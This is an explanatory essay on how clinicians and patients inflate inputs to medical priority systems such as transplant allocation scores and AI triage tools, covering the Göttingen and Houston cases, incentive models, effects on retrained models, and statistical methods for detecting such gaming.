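A hospital can mislead with accurate results by delaying the good ones. If a patient's creatinine improves on Monday and the hospital reports it on Friday, the patient's score stays too high for four days. One late report does not prove gaming, because laboratories and offices are slow. Comparing the delays for improved results with those for worse ones is more informative. Even a difference there may have an innocent explanation, since patients who are getting worse receive more attention and more tests.

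The nurse who distrusts the AI isn't gaming when she enters the level she believes is right, under her own name, where anyone can compare it with the recommendation. She may well be wrong, and the earlier evidence on nurses who often disagree with the software suggests that some of them are wrong a lot, but that is a problem of accuracy. If she instead hides her disagreement and inflates the pain rating until the software recommends level 2, she is gaming, even if the patient does need to be seen at once. The record now contains a false pain rating, and whoever later uses it to check the software will wrongly conclude that the software got this patient right.

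By the same questions, the patient with the form is gaming too. He has stated something false to get a result he couldn't get by answering truthfully. He deserves much less blame than the surgeon, though, because he may only want some way to get care, and the people who designed the form left him none. A patient who ticks "chest pain" because he can't tell whether tightness counts is guessing, not gaming, and he is probably right to guess on the safe side.

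The surgeon's false report is clearly gaming. The original MELD formula uses a creatinine value of 4 mg/dL for any patient who has had dialysis twice in a week, regardless of the blood test, because dialysis lowers creatinine and hides how badly the kidneys are working. If the patient's true value is 1 mg/dL, a false report of dialysis adds 9.57 × ln 4, or about 13 points. All 13 belong to the first bracket, the gap between the report and the truth.

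### The Göttingen liver case

The surgeon's case has a real counterpart in Germany, where the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed in the summer of 2012 that doctors had given false information about patients waiting for livers. According to *Impact of gender and professional education on attitudes towards financial incentives*, a commission of the German Medical Association found breaches at liver transplant clinics in Göttingen, Münster, Munich and Leipzig. Doctors were accused of both falsifying data and straining the interpretation of the rules to favour their own patients.

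The best-known prosecution concerned a transplant surgeon in Göttingen. German hospitals report patient data to Eurotransplant, which matches organs to patients in eight countries. Reports from Göttingen listed dialysis that some patients had not received. The surgeon also put patients with alcohol-related liver disease on the waiting list before they had completed the six months of abstinence that the guidelines then required. The surgeon was acquitted. A Japanese case note, 山本 (2020), *ゲッティンゲン移植スキャンダルにおける無罪判決*, lists the charges as eleven counts of attempted manslaughter and three of bodily injury resulting in death, arising from transplants in 2010 and 2011.

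The attempted manslaughter charges concerned the patients who had been ahead in the queue and might die without the liver. Prosecutors would have struggled to prove that a particular patient died for this reason, but an attempt charge does not require a death. In March 2013 a higher court in Braunschweig accepted in principle that knowingly false reports to Eurotransplant can amount to attempted killing of the patients passed over, as Böse summarises in *Zum versuchten Totschlag durch Manipulation der Zuteilung von Spenderorganen*. One of the conditions was that the doctor knew nobody would check the reports.

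In May 2015 the regional court in Göttingen (Landgericht Göttingen, 2015) acquitted the surgeon on every count. Prosecutors appealed, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2017) upheld the acquittal in June 2017.

The court's reasoning on intent explains why homicide law is so poorly suited to gaming. Because the surgeon had at most cut off another patient's chance of rescue, rather than attacked anyone, the court required him to have believed that the patient would almost certainly have survived with the organ. Liver transplants are risky and the next patient might have received another offer, so a doctor can falsify a report without believing this.

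Breaking the allocation guidelines was not a crime in itself either. The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) had written them, and the court held that breaching such rules can be punished as a crime only if parliament has clearly provided for it. The court also found the six-month rule on alcohol unconstitutional. In December 2017 the association issued a joint statement with the health ministry and other bodies to tell transplant centres how the ruling affected the guidelines (Bundesärztekammer, 2017).

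By then parliament had changed the law for later cases. Since August 2013, Germany's Transplantation Act has made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to intentionally record or report a patient's state of health falsely in order to give that patient priority on the waiting list. The offence did not exist when the Göttingen transplants took place, so the courts could not apply it to the surgeon. It does not require prosecutors to prove intent to kill, so they no longer have to show what the doctor believed about the patients who were passed over. But because it covers falsehoods about health, it does not appear to apply to a doctor who gives a patient an unneeded treatment and reports it truthfully.

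The legal scholar Duttge writes in *Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin und die Frage nach ihrer angemessenen Sanktionierung* that hardly anyone now seriously disputes that transparency and effective checks were largely missing at the time.

The scandal's wider damage is less certain. *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* reports that organ donations in Germany fell by a third after 2010, reaching a low in 2017, when there were 797 donors for 9,697 waiting patients. Many people blame the scandal for this decline, but surveys found that support for donation stayed high, and the share of Germans with a donor card almost doubled within a decade, which is evidence against a collapse of trust.

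### The Houston case

In a Texas criminal case, false data allegedly had the opposite effect. In January 2026 a federal grand jury indicted John Stevenson Bynon Jr., the former head of liver transplantation at Houston's Memorial Hermann hospital, on five counts of making false statements in health care matters. Prosecutors allege that his entries left patients on the national waiting list but unable to receive organ offers, often for months, and that neither the patients nor other members of their care teams knew (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records*, 2026).

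The entries at issue were donor acceptance criteria, such as the age and weight of the donors whose organs a hospital would accept for a patient. These criteria filter the offers that reach the patient but don't change the patient's MELD score. Law&Crime's *Doctor blocked patients from organ transplants by 'manipulating' donor criteria* recounts a *New York Times* report that one patient's entry allowed only a liver from a 300-pound toddler. A patient with an entry like that stays on the list but never gets an organ.

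CBS News' *Renowned Houston surgeon allegedly faked records to block patients' liver transplants* describes the indictment's allegations about five patients between March 2023 and March 2024. Three of them died. One had been ineligible for offers for about 149 days, and another for about 69. The third, who urgently needed a transplant, died two days after the alleged false entry. The other two patients received livers at different hospitals. Neither the indictment nor the prosecutors' statement gives a motive.

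Bynon denies any crime. ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records* (2026) describes his motion to dismiss the case, in which he acknowledges changing the criteria for the five patients. He says that they were too ill for surgery, that he kept them active on the list until they improved, and that this was consistent with guidance from the COVID-19 pandemic. The national list has an inactive status that openly stops offers to candidates who are temporarily unfit for a transplant.

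The hospital closed its liver and kidney programme in 2024 and reopened it a year later. In February 2025 OPTN imposed its most severe sanction, declaring the hospital a member not in good standing. Bynon has pleaded not guilty, and three civil suits are under way. He was due back in federal court on 20 August 2026 (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026, *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records*). No report of a verdict had appeared by early October.

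Even if prosecutors prove everything they allege, this would not be gaming as defined here, because the entries made the patients less likely to get an organ. But it may have been possible for the same reason gaming is, which is that others rely on the data a hospital enters to decide who gets an organ. A reviewer who looks only for patients who seem too sick on paper would miss a patient whose recorded criteria no donor could meet.

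### Loyalty to one patient and fairness to the rest

Many people who bend the rules for a patient think of it as part of the job. Hull and colleagues describe how a transplant doctor's duty to argue for the patient can conflict with the duty to look after a very scarce resource. The first duty is more concrete because only the doctor's own patient is in the room.

The argument for bending the rules is stronger when the score is wrong, as it can be for heart patients who can't use the devices that bring a higher status. A doctor who exaggerates for such a patient can argue that the result is closer to what an accurate score would have given. The argument is stronger still in the Göttingen case, where one of the rules the surgeon broke turned out to be unconstitutional.

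This justifies challenging the score, but not deceiving the people who use it. A doctor who files an honest exception request lets a board refuse it, and if many doctors file the same request, the rule-makers learn that the criteria are failing a group of patients. A false report helps one patient and hides the fault in the criteria from everyone else. A public challenge to the alcohol rule could have helped every patient the rule excluded.

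Bending the rules for a patient differs from a lawyer's advocacy, though defenders of the practice could point out that a lawyer is also loyal to one client and that the defence isn't expected to worry about the prosecution's case. A lawyer may not forge evidence, and a court has someone on the other side to answer the argument. When a doctor inflates a patient's claim, the patients who lose out don't know there was anything to contest.

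When some doctors inflate their claims, the patients whose doctors tell the truth are less likely to get a heart. Suppose that 100 equally ill candidates are waiting and 40 hearts will arrive in time, so that each candidate has a 40% chance. If the doctors of 20 candidates inflate their claims and all 20 get hearts, the other 80 share the remaining 20 hearts, and their chance falls to 25%.

An honest doctor in this position has a real grievance, and it is the best excuse for joining in. If one more doctor inflates a claim, that doctor's patient sees their chance rise from 25% to 100%, while the chance of each of the 79 others falls by just under one percentage point. No doctor would notice a loss that small, but together the losses equal the 75 points that the favoured patient gained. If the favoured patient is less ill than the others, the inflated claim is not only unfair but probably also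 leads to more deaths.

Open advocacy has a milder version of the same problem. Hull and colleagues discuss patients, mostly older and white, who asked their cardiologists for priority when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. They argue that relying on individual doctors' pleas is likely to favour people who already have better access to care. A doctor who openly requests an exception isn't deceiving anyone, but patients without a persistent doctor still lack that help.

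Surveys about insurance show that many doctors have acted out of loyalty to their patients. *Physician Manipulation of Reimbursement Rules for Patients* (Wynia et al., 2000) surveyed 720 US doctors in 1998. In the previous year, 39% had at least sometimes exaggerated a patient's condition, changed a billing diagnosis or reported symptoms the patient didn't have, to secure coverage for care they thought necessary. *Lying for Patients* (Freeman et al., 1999) gave 169 internists written cases and asked whether deceiving the insurer would be acceptable. About 58% approved of deception to get a patient heart bypass surgery, but fewer than 3% approved of it for cosmetic nose surgery.

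These figures are more than 25 years old and come from one country during a bitter period of cost-cutting by insurers. The doctors in the 1998 survey reported their own behaviour, so the true rate could be higher, and doctors who approve of deception in a written case may not practise it themselves. Neither survey dealt with waiting lists or triage software. Deceiving an insurer takes money from a company, which a doctor may find easier to excuse than taking a liver from another patient. But the gap between bypass surgery and cosmetic surgery suggests that doctors are most willing to deceive when the medical need is serious, and nearly everyone on a transplant list is seriously ill.

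## Why an override channel creates pressure to inflate

A doctor tempted to exaggerate for a seriously ill patient has reason to consider how likely the claim is to succeed and what happens if it fails. Both depend heavily on the override rules, and a small model helps to show which rules encourage weak claims.

### What a weak request is worth

Suppose a transplant doctor is considering a weak exception request, meaning one for a patient who isn't ill enough to deserve the higher priority. Five quantities matter:

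- *V* is what the upgrade is worth to the doctor;
- *e* is the cost of making the request, mostly time and effort;
- *a* is the probability that the reviewers approve it;
- *r* is the probability that, if they refuse it, the patient has already received the benefit;
- *F* is the penalty for a refusal.

The upgrade pays off if the reviewers approve the request, or if they refuse it too late. The penalty applies only if they refuse. A weak request is therefore worth making when

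*V*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*] > *e* + (1 − *a*)*F*.

The gaming pressure is the left side minus the right side. The table uses invented numbers, with *V* = 10 and *e* = 1 throughout.

| Chance of approval (*a*) | Chance of benefit despite refusal (*r*) | Penalty (*F*) | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
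| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the reviewers approve half of all weak requests, making one is easily worth it for the doctor, even if the patient gets nothing until they decide. If a stricter board approves only one in ten, the doctor breaks even. But if a fifth of refused patients have already had the benefit by the time the stricter board rules, the expected gain from a weak request is 2.8, where 1 is breaking even.

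The value of *r* depends on how long the review takes. If a patient at the higher status has a 3% chance each day of getting a heart, the patient has a 19% chance of a transplant before a board refuses the request a week later. Cutting the review to two days lowers that chance to about 6%, but the benefit of a weak request is still about 1.5, which is greater than the burden of making it. US heart boards review many requests after the new status has taken effect, and a refusal cannot reverse a transplant that has already happened.

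A penalty of 2 is enough to cancel the gain when the board is strict, even with late review. When the board approves half of weak requests, the penalty would have to be 8, because it applies only half the time. A penalty that large also affects honest doctors. Suppose a patient really is ill enough but has a rare disease that is hard to document, so the board would approve the request only 40% of the time. If the patient gets nothing before the decision, the request has an expected gain of 4 and an expected cost of 5.8, and an honest doctor would do better not to ask.

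The penalty a board needs therefore depends on its accuracy and timing. A small penalty is enough if the board recognises weak requests and rules before the higher priority takes effect, but a board that often misjudges weak requests needs a penalty so harsh that it also discourages deserving ones. It is hard to tell which kind a real board is, because its overall approval rate combines strong and weak requests.

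An emergency nurse needs nobody's approval to upgrade a patient, so *a* is 1, but the nurse gains so little from upgrading a stranger that *V* is close to zero. For a patient filling in an online form, *V* may be large, and exaggerating takes a few seconds.

### How inflation spreads

Suppose an emergency department has three urgent places and three truly urgent patients, so each patient gets one. Three more patients then arrive with inflated claims that staff can't tell from the real ones. Six patients now compete for three places, and each truly urgent patient's chance of getting one falls to one half.

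As with the 100 heart candidates earlier, an honest clinician now has a reason to exaggerate too. If exaggerating would put an urgent patient ahead of the other five, it would raise that patient's chance from one half back to certainty. The upgrade is still worth 10, so that is a gain of 5, minus 1 for exaggerating. The other five patients would then compete for two places, with a 40% chance each, so their clinicians would have even more reason to exaggerate.

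If all six exaggerate equally, everyone is back at one half. The truly urgent patients are no better off than if their clinicians had stayed honest, and the records no longer show who they are. No single clinician can fix this by reporting honestly again, because that would put their own patient last.

The example assumes that staff rely only on the recorded claims. In a real emergency department, a doctor who examines the patients will often see which can wait. Inflation is more likely to spread where reviewers see only paperwork, as they generally do in transplant allocation.

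### Changing the inputs to cross a line

A doctor can also raise a patient's priority without any request, by changing an input. *Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), sets out the basic theory of this behavior as a game. One player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other sees the rule and can then change their own inputs. Rejection scores −1 and acceptance +1, so being accepted instead of rejected is worth 2 points, but changing inputs deducts points. People the rule already accepts change nothing. The rest look for the change that would get them accepted with the smallest deduction, and make it only if the deduction is less than 2.

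Hardt and colleagues use school admissions as an example. Children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school, so a school might use the number of books at home to predict success. Parents who find out can then fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" only for methods that are honest and within the rules. That would include choosing a balloon pump to raise a patient's priority and recording it truthfully, but not inventing a symptom, although the same calculation applies to both.

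Suppose a triage score of 50 puts a patient in the urgent tier, reaching that tier brings a benefit of 10, and each point of inflation subtracts 2 from that benefit. Raising a true score of 46 to 50 leaves a net benefit of 2, so inflating is worthwhile. Raising a 44 to 50 leaves a net loss of 2, so it isn't. Everyone with a true score between 45 and 50 has a reason to inflate.

The designers could respond by raising the line to 55. Inflating a score of 49 to 55 would take 12 units of effort, which is too much, while inflating a score of 51 would take only 8. If everyone behaves as calculated, the right patients get in. But the patient at 51, who already deserved a place, gets one only if the doctor inflates the score. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes the general problem that fully qualified people have to make an extra effort to be accepted because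 others might game the rule. In triage that extra effort may be a false statement, so a rule designed to defeat gaming can penalise honest doctors.

Some people can also inflate scores more easily than others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models groups that need different amounts of effort to make the same change. If a small hospital with few specialists needs 4 units of effort to raise a score by one point, its patient at 51 would need 16 units to reach 55, and would lose a place that an equally ill patient at a larger hospital would get.

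Hardt and colleagues proved that a program can learn from examples a rule almost as accurate as any rule could be against people who game it, provided the costs of gaming have a fairly simple structure. Each possible starting position and each possible new position must have a value, and the cost of a move must be the new position's value minus the starting position's value, or zero if that is negative. For costs in general, they showed that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their cost estimates were wrong. The method still needs a rough estimate of the costs, and nobody seems to have measured what it costs a doctor or nurse to exaggerate a symptom.

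### Cliff edges and cheaper routes

In the example with the line at 50, a patient at 49 can gain 10 by giving up 2, because one more point changes the decision. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) notes that a person just short of a sharp boundary may be able to reverse the decision by giving up almost nothing. If the same benefit of 10 were spread evenly over a 100-point scale, each point would be worth 0.1, and nobody would give up 2 to gain one. This is one argument for continuous scores, although Anagnostides and colleagues warn that people could still manipulate the inputs.

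Each US heart status covers patients in very different degrees of danger. Among the most urgent candidates who died, Anagnostides and colleagues found that the middle half died between 13 and 118 days after listing. (Their figures for this group include some data from before the 2018 rules.) Making a patient look sicker within that tier therefore gained little, but getting a patient into it could gain a great deal. Waiting time also counts within a status, which may encourage centres to list patients earlier than they need to.

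An exception request is another way to get a patient over the threshold, and often an easier one. A patient with a score of 30 would need 20 points of inflation, which subtracts 40 from the payoff for an upgrade that adds only 10. Filing a request subtracts 1 wherever the patient starts. If the board approves half of weak requests, rules in time and imposes no penalty, a request brings an expected net gain of 4. Inflating the score brings more than that only for patients less than 3 points below the threshold. Requests therefore make gaming worthwhile for patients whose scores are too low to be worth inflating. Real reviewers probably refuse such far-fetched claims more often, which would weaken the effect but might not remove it.

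The override channel can also reduce gaming, because it lets a doctor argue openly for a patient whom the score underrates. Without it, the doctor could help that patient only by being dishonest.

Sometimes a doctor can gain priority for a patient by choosing when to report. US transplant centres must update the MELD scores of the sickest liver patients every seven days, and those of other patients every month, every three months or once a year. They may also report sooner. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026), in *When to Request Evidence?*, model a centre that can test a patient and then decide whether to report the result. If the allocator hasn't asked for a test, it can't tell whether the centre didn't test or tested and withheld the result. When tests are cheap, the centre may run extra ones and report only the results that help its patient. In their model, the allocator often does best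 by asking for new evidence more readily when the last report favoured the patient. That puts more of the burden of testing on patients who look sick, including those who really are.

### When inflated records train the next model

Developers of machine-learned scores often retrain them on recent records, which include whatever people did to get round the previous version.

The effect on the next model depends on what it learns to predict. Suppose it predicts heart attacks, and 20 of every 100 patients who report chest pain are having one. Then another 100 patients report chest pain they don't have, and 2 of them are having a heart attack anyway. The heart attack rate among patients who report chest pain falls to 22 in 200, or 11%. The next model assigns about half as much risk to reported chest pain, so patients who really have it are more likely to wait.

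A model that learns from the levels nurses assign has the opposite problem. If a nurse raised a patient to level 2 without good reason, the record shows level 2 as the right answer, and the next model learns to recommend it for similar patients.

Even a good override can distort the data used to train the next model. Suppose a nurse raises the priority of a patient whom the software scored too low, doctors treat him early, and he recovers. The record now contains a low score and a good outcome, as if the software had been right. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated a related effect by adding treatments that a model's warnings might have prompted. As those treatments became more common and more effective, the model's measured accuracy fell sharply, although its true accuracy hadn't changed. A hospital that mistook this for a real decline might retrain or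 abandon a good model.

Developers already face a similar problem. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new version of a Scottish risk score. GPs could already see the previous version and might act on it, so the developers had to consider that the old score had influenced the data for the new one.

Errors can also build up over several model updates. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this with intensive-care records and found that the false-alarm rate rose with each update when clinicians accepted every prediction. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model can eventually predict its own past outputs instead of what happens to patients. By then, no one can use the records to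 separate human errors from the machine's. A review, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), adds that false alarms may increase while a standard overall measure of performance looks stable, and that retraining on the full history seems safer than retraining on only recent data.

But leaving a model alone has drawbacks too. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model for emergency triage on data from 2018 to 2023. The original version was 83.0% accurate on average, while one retrained every six months was 85.9% accurate. Neither this work nor the simulations by Adam and colleagues dealt with gaming. No published study appears to have followed gamed inputs or overrides from a deployed AI triage tool into the model that replaced it, so we don't know how much damage they do.

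Some developers want to train models on overrides. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that an override is expert feedback, and sorts overrides by cause. A clinician may know something that isn't in the record, disagree with the recommendation, lack time or staff, be following a local protocol, or lack the skill to carry the recommendation out. None of these categories covers an override made to gain priority. If a clinician falsely claimed to know something about the patient, the override would look like one prompted by information missing from the record, and the model might learn from it.

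Singh and colleagues propose checking what the model learns against patients' outcomes. They also warn that if a model wrongly stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer override it, so they stop producing the data that might have corrected the mistake. Their proposal comes from a company and concerns chronic disease, where doctors see the same patients for years. They have not yet published tests of it.

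### What is proved about repeated retraining

A hospital might hope to eventually solve gaming by retraining its model regularly to adjust to the latest tricks. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining converges. They call a model stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining doesn't change it.

Their main theorem has three conditions. The measure of error must curve upward everywhere by at least some amount γ, which leaves one clear best setting for any given data. The slope of that measure must change gradually, at a rate of no more than β. And the data must not react too strongly to the model. If ε is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model, retraining converges when

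ε < γ/β.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, the distance at least halves every round. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

One of their examples, translated into triage, shows why sharp thresholds matter here too. Suppose a model predicts the risk for one group of patients. If the prediction is at least 50%, the hospital treats them at once and none of them deteriorates. Otherwise they wait, and all of them deteriorate. A prediction of high risk therefore produces records of patients who stayed well, so the retrained model predicts 0% risk. The hospital lets the next patients wait, they all deteriorate, and the next model predicts 100% risk. Retraining alternates between these two predictions forever. Real hospitals respond less extremely, but priority tiers do turn small changes in a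 score into large changes in care, so the theorem's guarantee may not cover them.

Gaming can also continue after a model becomes stable, because a stable model is the best model for data that may still be full of inflated claims. In strategic classification, the theorem implies that a stable model performs nearly as well as any model could against people who game it, provided that changing the model doesn't change the data too much. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same response, but doctors can learn new ways to get round a score that hasn't changed.

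A newer result covers cases where the model has a much stronger influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a model learns from the levels that nurses assign, and that each level is 10% the nurse's own judgement and 90% the software's last recommendation. Retraining then gives

new model = 0.1 × nurses' judgement + 0.9 × old model.

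Each round removes a tenth of the remaining gap between the model and the nurses' judgement. After 22 rounds, about 90% of the original gap is gone, even though the nurses mostly deferred to the software.

When the model's influence is stronger still, developers have to add a penalty that keeps its predictions small. Hardt shows that the cases then keep their ranking, but the absolute numbers may change. The ranking would be enough to order patients, but many triage tools also use fixed thresholds to turn probabilities into triage levels, and those thresholds would need adjusting. If the model's influence varies between types of patient, even the ranking can change.

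These results are more reassuring about deference than about inflation. If nurses consistently exaggerate for a certain kind of patient, whatever the software recommends, the model will converge on a judgement that includes the exaggeration. Retraining can't separate a persistent bias from real knowledge unless the data include something to check the judgement against, such as patients' later outcomes.

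### Clinicians are not calculators

The model can include conscience as an extra penalty for lying. This addresses an objection a doctor might raise, that most clinicians don't decide whether to lie by weighing the consequences. If a weak request brings a net gain of 4, a doctor whose penalty for dishonesty is greater than 4 won't file one. In the 1998 survey of US doctors, a majority reported deceiving insurers rarely or never, though doing so could benefit their patients considerably.

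Singh and colleagues argue that a doctor who sees two similar patients with different insurance will almost certainly treat them the same way. In their account, payment affects care more slowly, through the staff, equipment and routines that an organisation builds up. This account isn't a measurement, but it sounds plausible. It doesn't rule out gaming, because a hospital that routinely uses balloon pumps for borderline heart patients raises those patients' status even if no doctor thinks about priority at the bedside.

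The objection also matters for design, because treating honest people as cheats can hurt patients. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, use the term over-defence for a rule that guards against gaming that never happens. In the earlier example, designers raised the line from 50 to 55 because they expected inflation. If no doctor inflates, every patient with a true score between 50 and 55 loses a place they deserved. Lv and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which people misjudge their chances and exaggerate more than a calculating person would. They didn't study clinicians or professional norms, so their work doesn't show which error is more likely in a hospital.

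The organ data suggest that norms don't fully protect the system. After the 2018 rules gave patients on balloon pumps a higher status, the share of patients on a pump while waiting for a heart rose from 7.0% to 24.9%, according to research that Anagnostides and colleagues cite. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez cite evidence that liver centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority, but tend to delay reporting those that lower it until the end of the permitted period. Some of the new pumps were surely justified, and neither pattern requires anyone to lie. Norms may be better at stopping doctors from inventing facts than from choosing whichever permitted option helps their own patient.

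## How inflated inputs are detected

Researchers look for gaming in transplant registry data by comparing treatment under a priority rule with, for example, treatment in the years before the rule changed or at hospitals that gain nothing from it. They need a comparison because the registry doesn't record doctors' motives, or how the same doctors would have treated the same patients if priority had not been at stake. The evidence is less convincing when the comparison is a poor substitute for that missing information.

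### Before and after a rule change

When a rule changes, the priority a patient gets for receiving a treatment changes on a known date, while the patients presumably stay much the same. If doctors start using the treatment far more often just as it begins to bring priority, the rule change is a likely reason.

The best-known example is the rise in balloon pump use, from 7.0% to 24.9%, after the October 2018 rules began to reward it. *Intra-Aortic Balloon Pump Bridging to Heart Transplantation* (Huckaby, Seese and colleagues, 2020) measured this rise using data on adult heart transplants from 2013 to 2019.

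The percentages are shares of the people who received hearts, not of everyone waiting, so they probably overstate how much doctors changed their treatment. Suppose 10 of every 100 waiting patients have a pump, both before and after a rule change. If having a pump doesn't affect who gets a heart, 10% of recipients will have one. If the new rule makes patients with pumps three times as likely as the others to get a heart, their share of recipients rises to 25%, even though no doctor has treated anyone differently.

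Counting the patients on the list doesn't entirely solve the problem. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compared high-urgency candidates who were not on ECMO before and after the change, and found that the share on balloon pumps rose from 12% to 42%. But "high-urgency" meant the top tier of the old system before the change and statuses 1 to 3 of the new one after it. Since a balloon pump is now one way to qualify for that group, the share of patients on pumps was bound to rise.

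*Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020) avoids both difficulties. It covers patients admitted to 14 cardiac intensive care units with shock from worsening heart failure, whether or not they were waiting for a transplant, and counts every kind of temporary heart device. Seven of the units were at US transplant centres. The other seven were in Canada or at US hospitals that don't perform transplants, so their doctors had much less to gain from the new rules.

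| Units | Device use before the change | Device use after the change |
|---|---|---|
| US transplant centres | 32 of 126 admissions (25.4%) | 52 of 122 admissions (42.6%) |
| Other units | 13 of 53 admissions (24.5%) | 20 of 83 admissions (24.1%) |

New research or better devices should have affected both groups. If the transplant centres had kept to their old rate, they would have used devices in about 31 of the later admissions instead of 52. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of getting a device roughly doubled, but the numbers are small and the plausible range is 1.1 to 4.2 times. Still, this is good evidence that the rules changed how doctors treated people.

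It is weaker evidence of gaming, because the new rules also changed when using a pump makes medical sense. A temporary pump keeps a patient in hospital, and Anagnostides and colleagues note that bleeding complications are associated with longer use. A doctor may therefore sensibly avoid the pump if a heart is likely to take months, but choose it if one will probably come within two weeks. Hospitals that don't perform transplants have no such reason to change how they use pumps.

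Researchers can also look for inflation by comparing actual listings with a forecast. *Practice changes at US transplant centers* (2020) reports that after the 2018 change to heart allocation policy, centres listed more candidates with pumps, ECMO and exception requests than expected, and fewer on drugs that strengthen the heartbeat. As a result, there were significantly more high-priority listings than anticipated. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* (Quader, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35% of candidates were listed at the top three statuses, against 25% in the equivalent group before the change, although the patients' overall severity of illness had not changed significantly. Inflation would produce this pattern, but so would a reform that deliberately gave a higher rank to patients whom the old tiers had underrated, as this one was meant to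 do for patients on temporary devices.

Tracking a single device can be misleading when doctors switch to another. *The changing landscape of temporary mechanical circulatory support* (2026) describes a dramatic rise in the use of the Impella, a small pump placed inside the heart, since the new system began. The rules also give priority to patients on the Impella. A fall in balloon pump use could therefore mean that doctors had stopped choosing devices to gain priority, or only that they had come to prefer a different device.

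### Where hospitals compete for the same organs

Liver allocation provides the reverse experiment, because a reform removed a reward. Until March 2002, US patients in intensive care ranked ahead of all local patients outside it, however ill those patients were. The University of Illinois was one of several liver centres competing in Chicago. Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, recounts allegations that some of its intensive care patients spent weekends at home and that one was eating dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. According to Snyder, Medicare, the federal insurance programme, eventually fined the university $2 million.

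On 1 March 2002, the MELD score replaced the old criteria for ranking liver transplant candidates, and being in intensive care no longer raised a patient's priority. The number of recipients from intensive care dropped abruptly, while the average recipient was, if anything, sicker than before. If the intensive care patients had really been the sickest, a ranking by laboratory results should still have selected many of them.

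That isn't conclusive on its own. A patient may need intensive care for an infection or a bleed that barely affects the MELD score. Some of these patients would lose priority under the new formula, so fewer recipients would come from intensive care even if every earlier admission had been justified.

Snyder therefore compared areas with different numbers of transplant centres. In the year before the reform, about 74% of livers stayed in the area where the donor died, so a centre with no local competitor gained little from moving a patient into intensive care. The patient mostly moved ahead of others at the same centre. Where several centres shared an area, the same move could win a liver from a competitor. After the reform, intensive care use and the share of relatively healthy patients in intensive care both fell most in the areas with the most centres.

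Areas with several centres may differ in other ways, such as having larger hospitals with more intensive care beds, but a constant difference can't explain a sudden change in March 2002. Snyder used monthly data and allowed each area to follow its own trend, which accounts for gradual changes too. Some versions of the analysis were not statistically significant, so the conclusion depends partly on the results being in the same direction across versions.

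More surprisingly, Snyder found no evidence that gaming in crowded markets had sent livers to healthier patients. If it had, recipients there should have become sicker than those elsewhere once the gaming stopped. Snyder concludes that competing centres each used intensive care to promote their own sickest patients, so the effects largely cancelled out. The practice still used up expensive beds. The effects presumably cancelled out only because most of the competitors took part, so patients at any centre that refused would have been at a disadvantage.

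An earlier study of hearts, *Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage 'gaming' of the waiting list?* (Scanlon, Hollenbeak and colleagues, 2004), found a similar link with competition. Centres facing more competition listed more patients in the most urgent category. The link was no longer statistically significant after 1999, when new rules made the listing criteria clearer, though it may not have disappeared. Snyder points out that this research used totals for each area. It could show that more patients carried the most urgent label, but not whether the hearts went to the wrong people.

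Hospital ownership may also matter. Burbano and Ostler (2018), in *Differences in Misconduct by Nonprofit, Public, and For-profit Organizations*, applied Snyder's method to liver centres under different types of ownership. They expected for-profit centres to be the most likely to break rules for money and nonprofit centres to be the most likely to break them to help patients directly, and they report results consistent with this. A regulator who looked only at the hospitals with the most to earn could therefore miss those where staff break rules because they think it is right.

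### Treatment that does not fit the patient

Another method is to compare how different hospitals treat similar patients. If one hospital puts half of its candidates on pumps while others with similar patients do so for a quarter, the first may be using pumps partly to move its candidates up the ranking. But its patients may also be sicker than its records show, or it may have a surgeon who is unusually good with the device.

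A hospital can also have a high rate of pump use by chance. Suppose the right rate is 25% and every hospital has 20 candidates a year. A hospital that decides each case honestly still has about a 1.4% chance of using pumps for ten or more of them. Among 100 such hospitals, one or two would typically reach at least twice the right rate in any year, so a regulator would need several years of data before accusing anyone.

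The comparison is more informative for patients who lack the usual medical reason for the treatment. The overtreatment research that Hull and colleagues cite took this approach with heart transplant candidates who were not in shock. A high rate of intensive treatment in that group is harder to explain by severity of illness, particularly if the rate rises with local competition.

*Impact of the new heart allocation policy* examined patients with stiff hearts, abnormally thick hearts or congenital heart disease, who generally don't benefit from the devices that the 2018 rules reward. Most joined the list at status 4, but they tended to be at status 2 by the time they received a heart. They seem to have got there mainly through balloon pumps rather than the exceptions created for their diseases.

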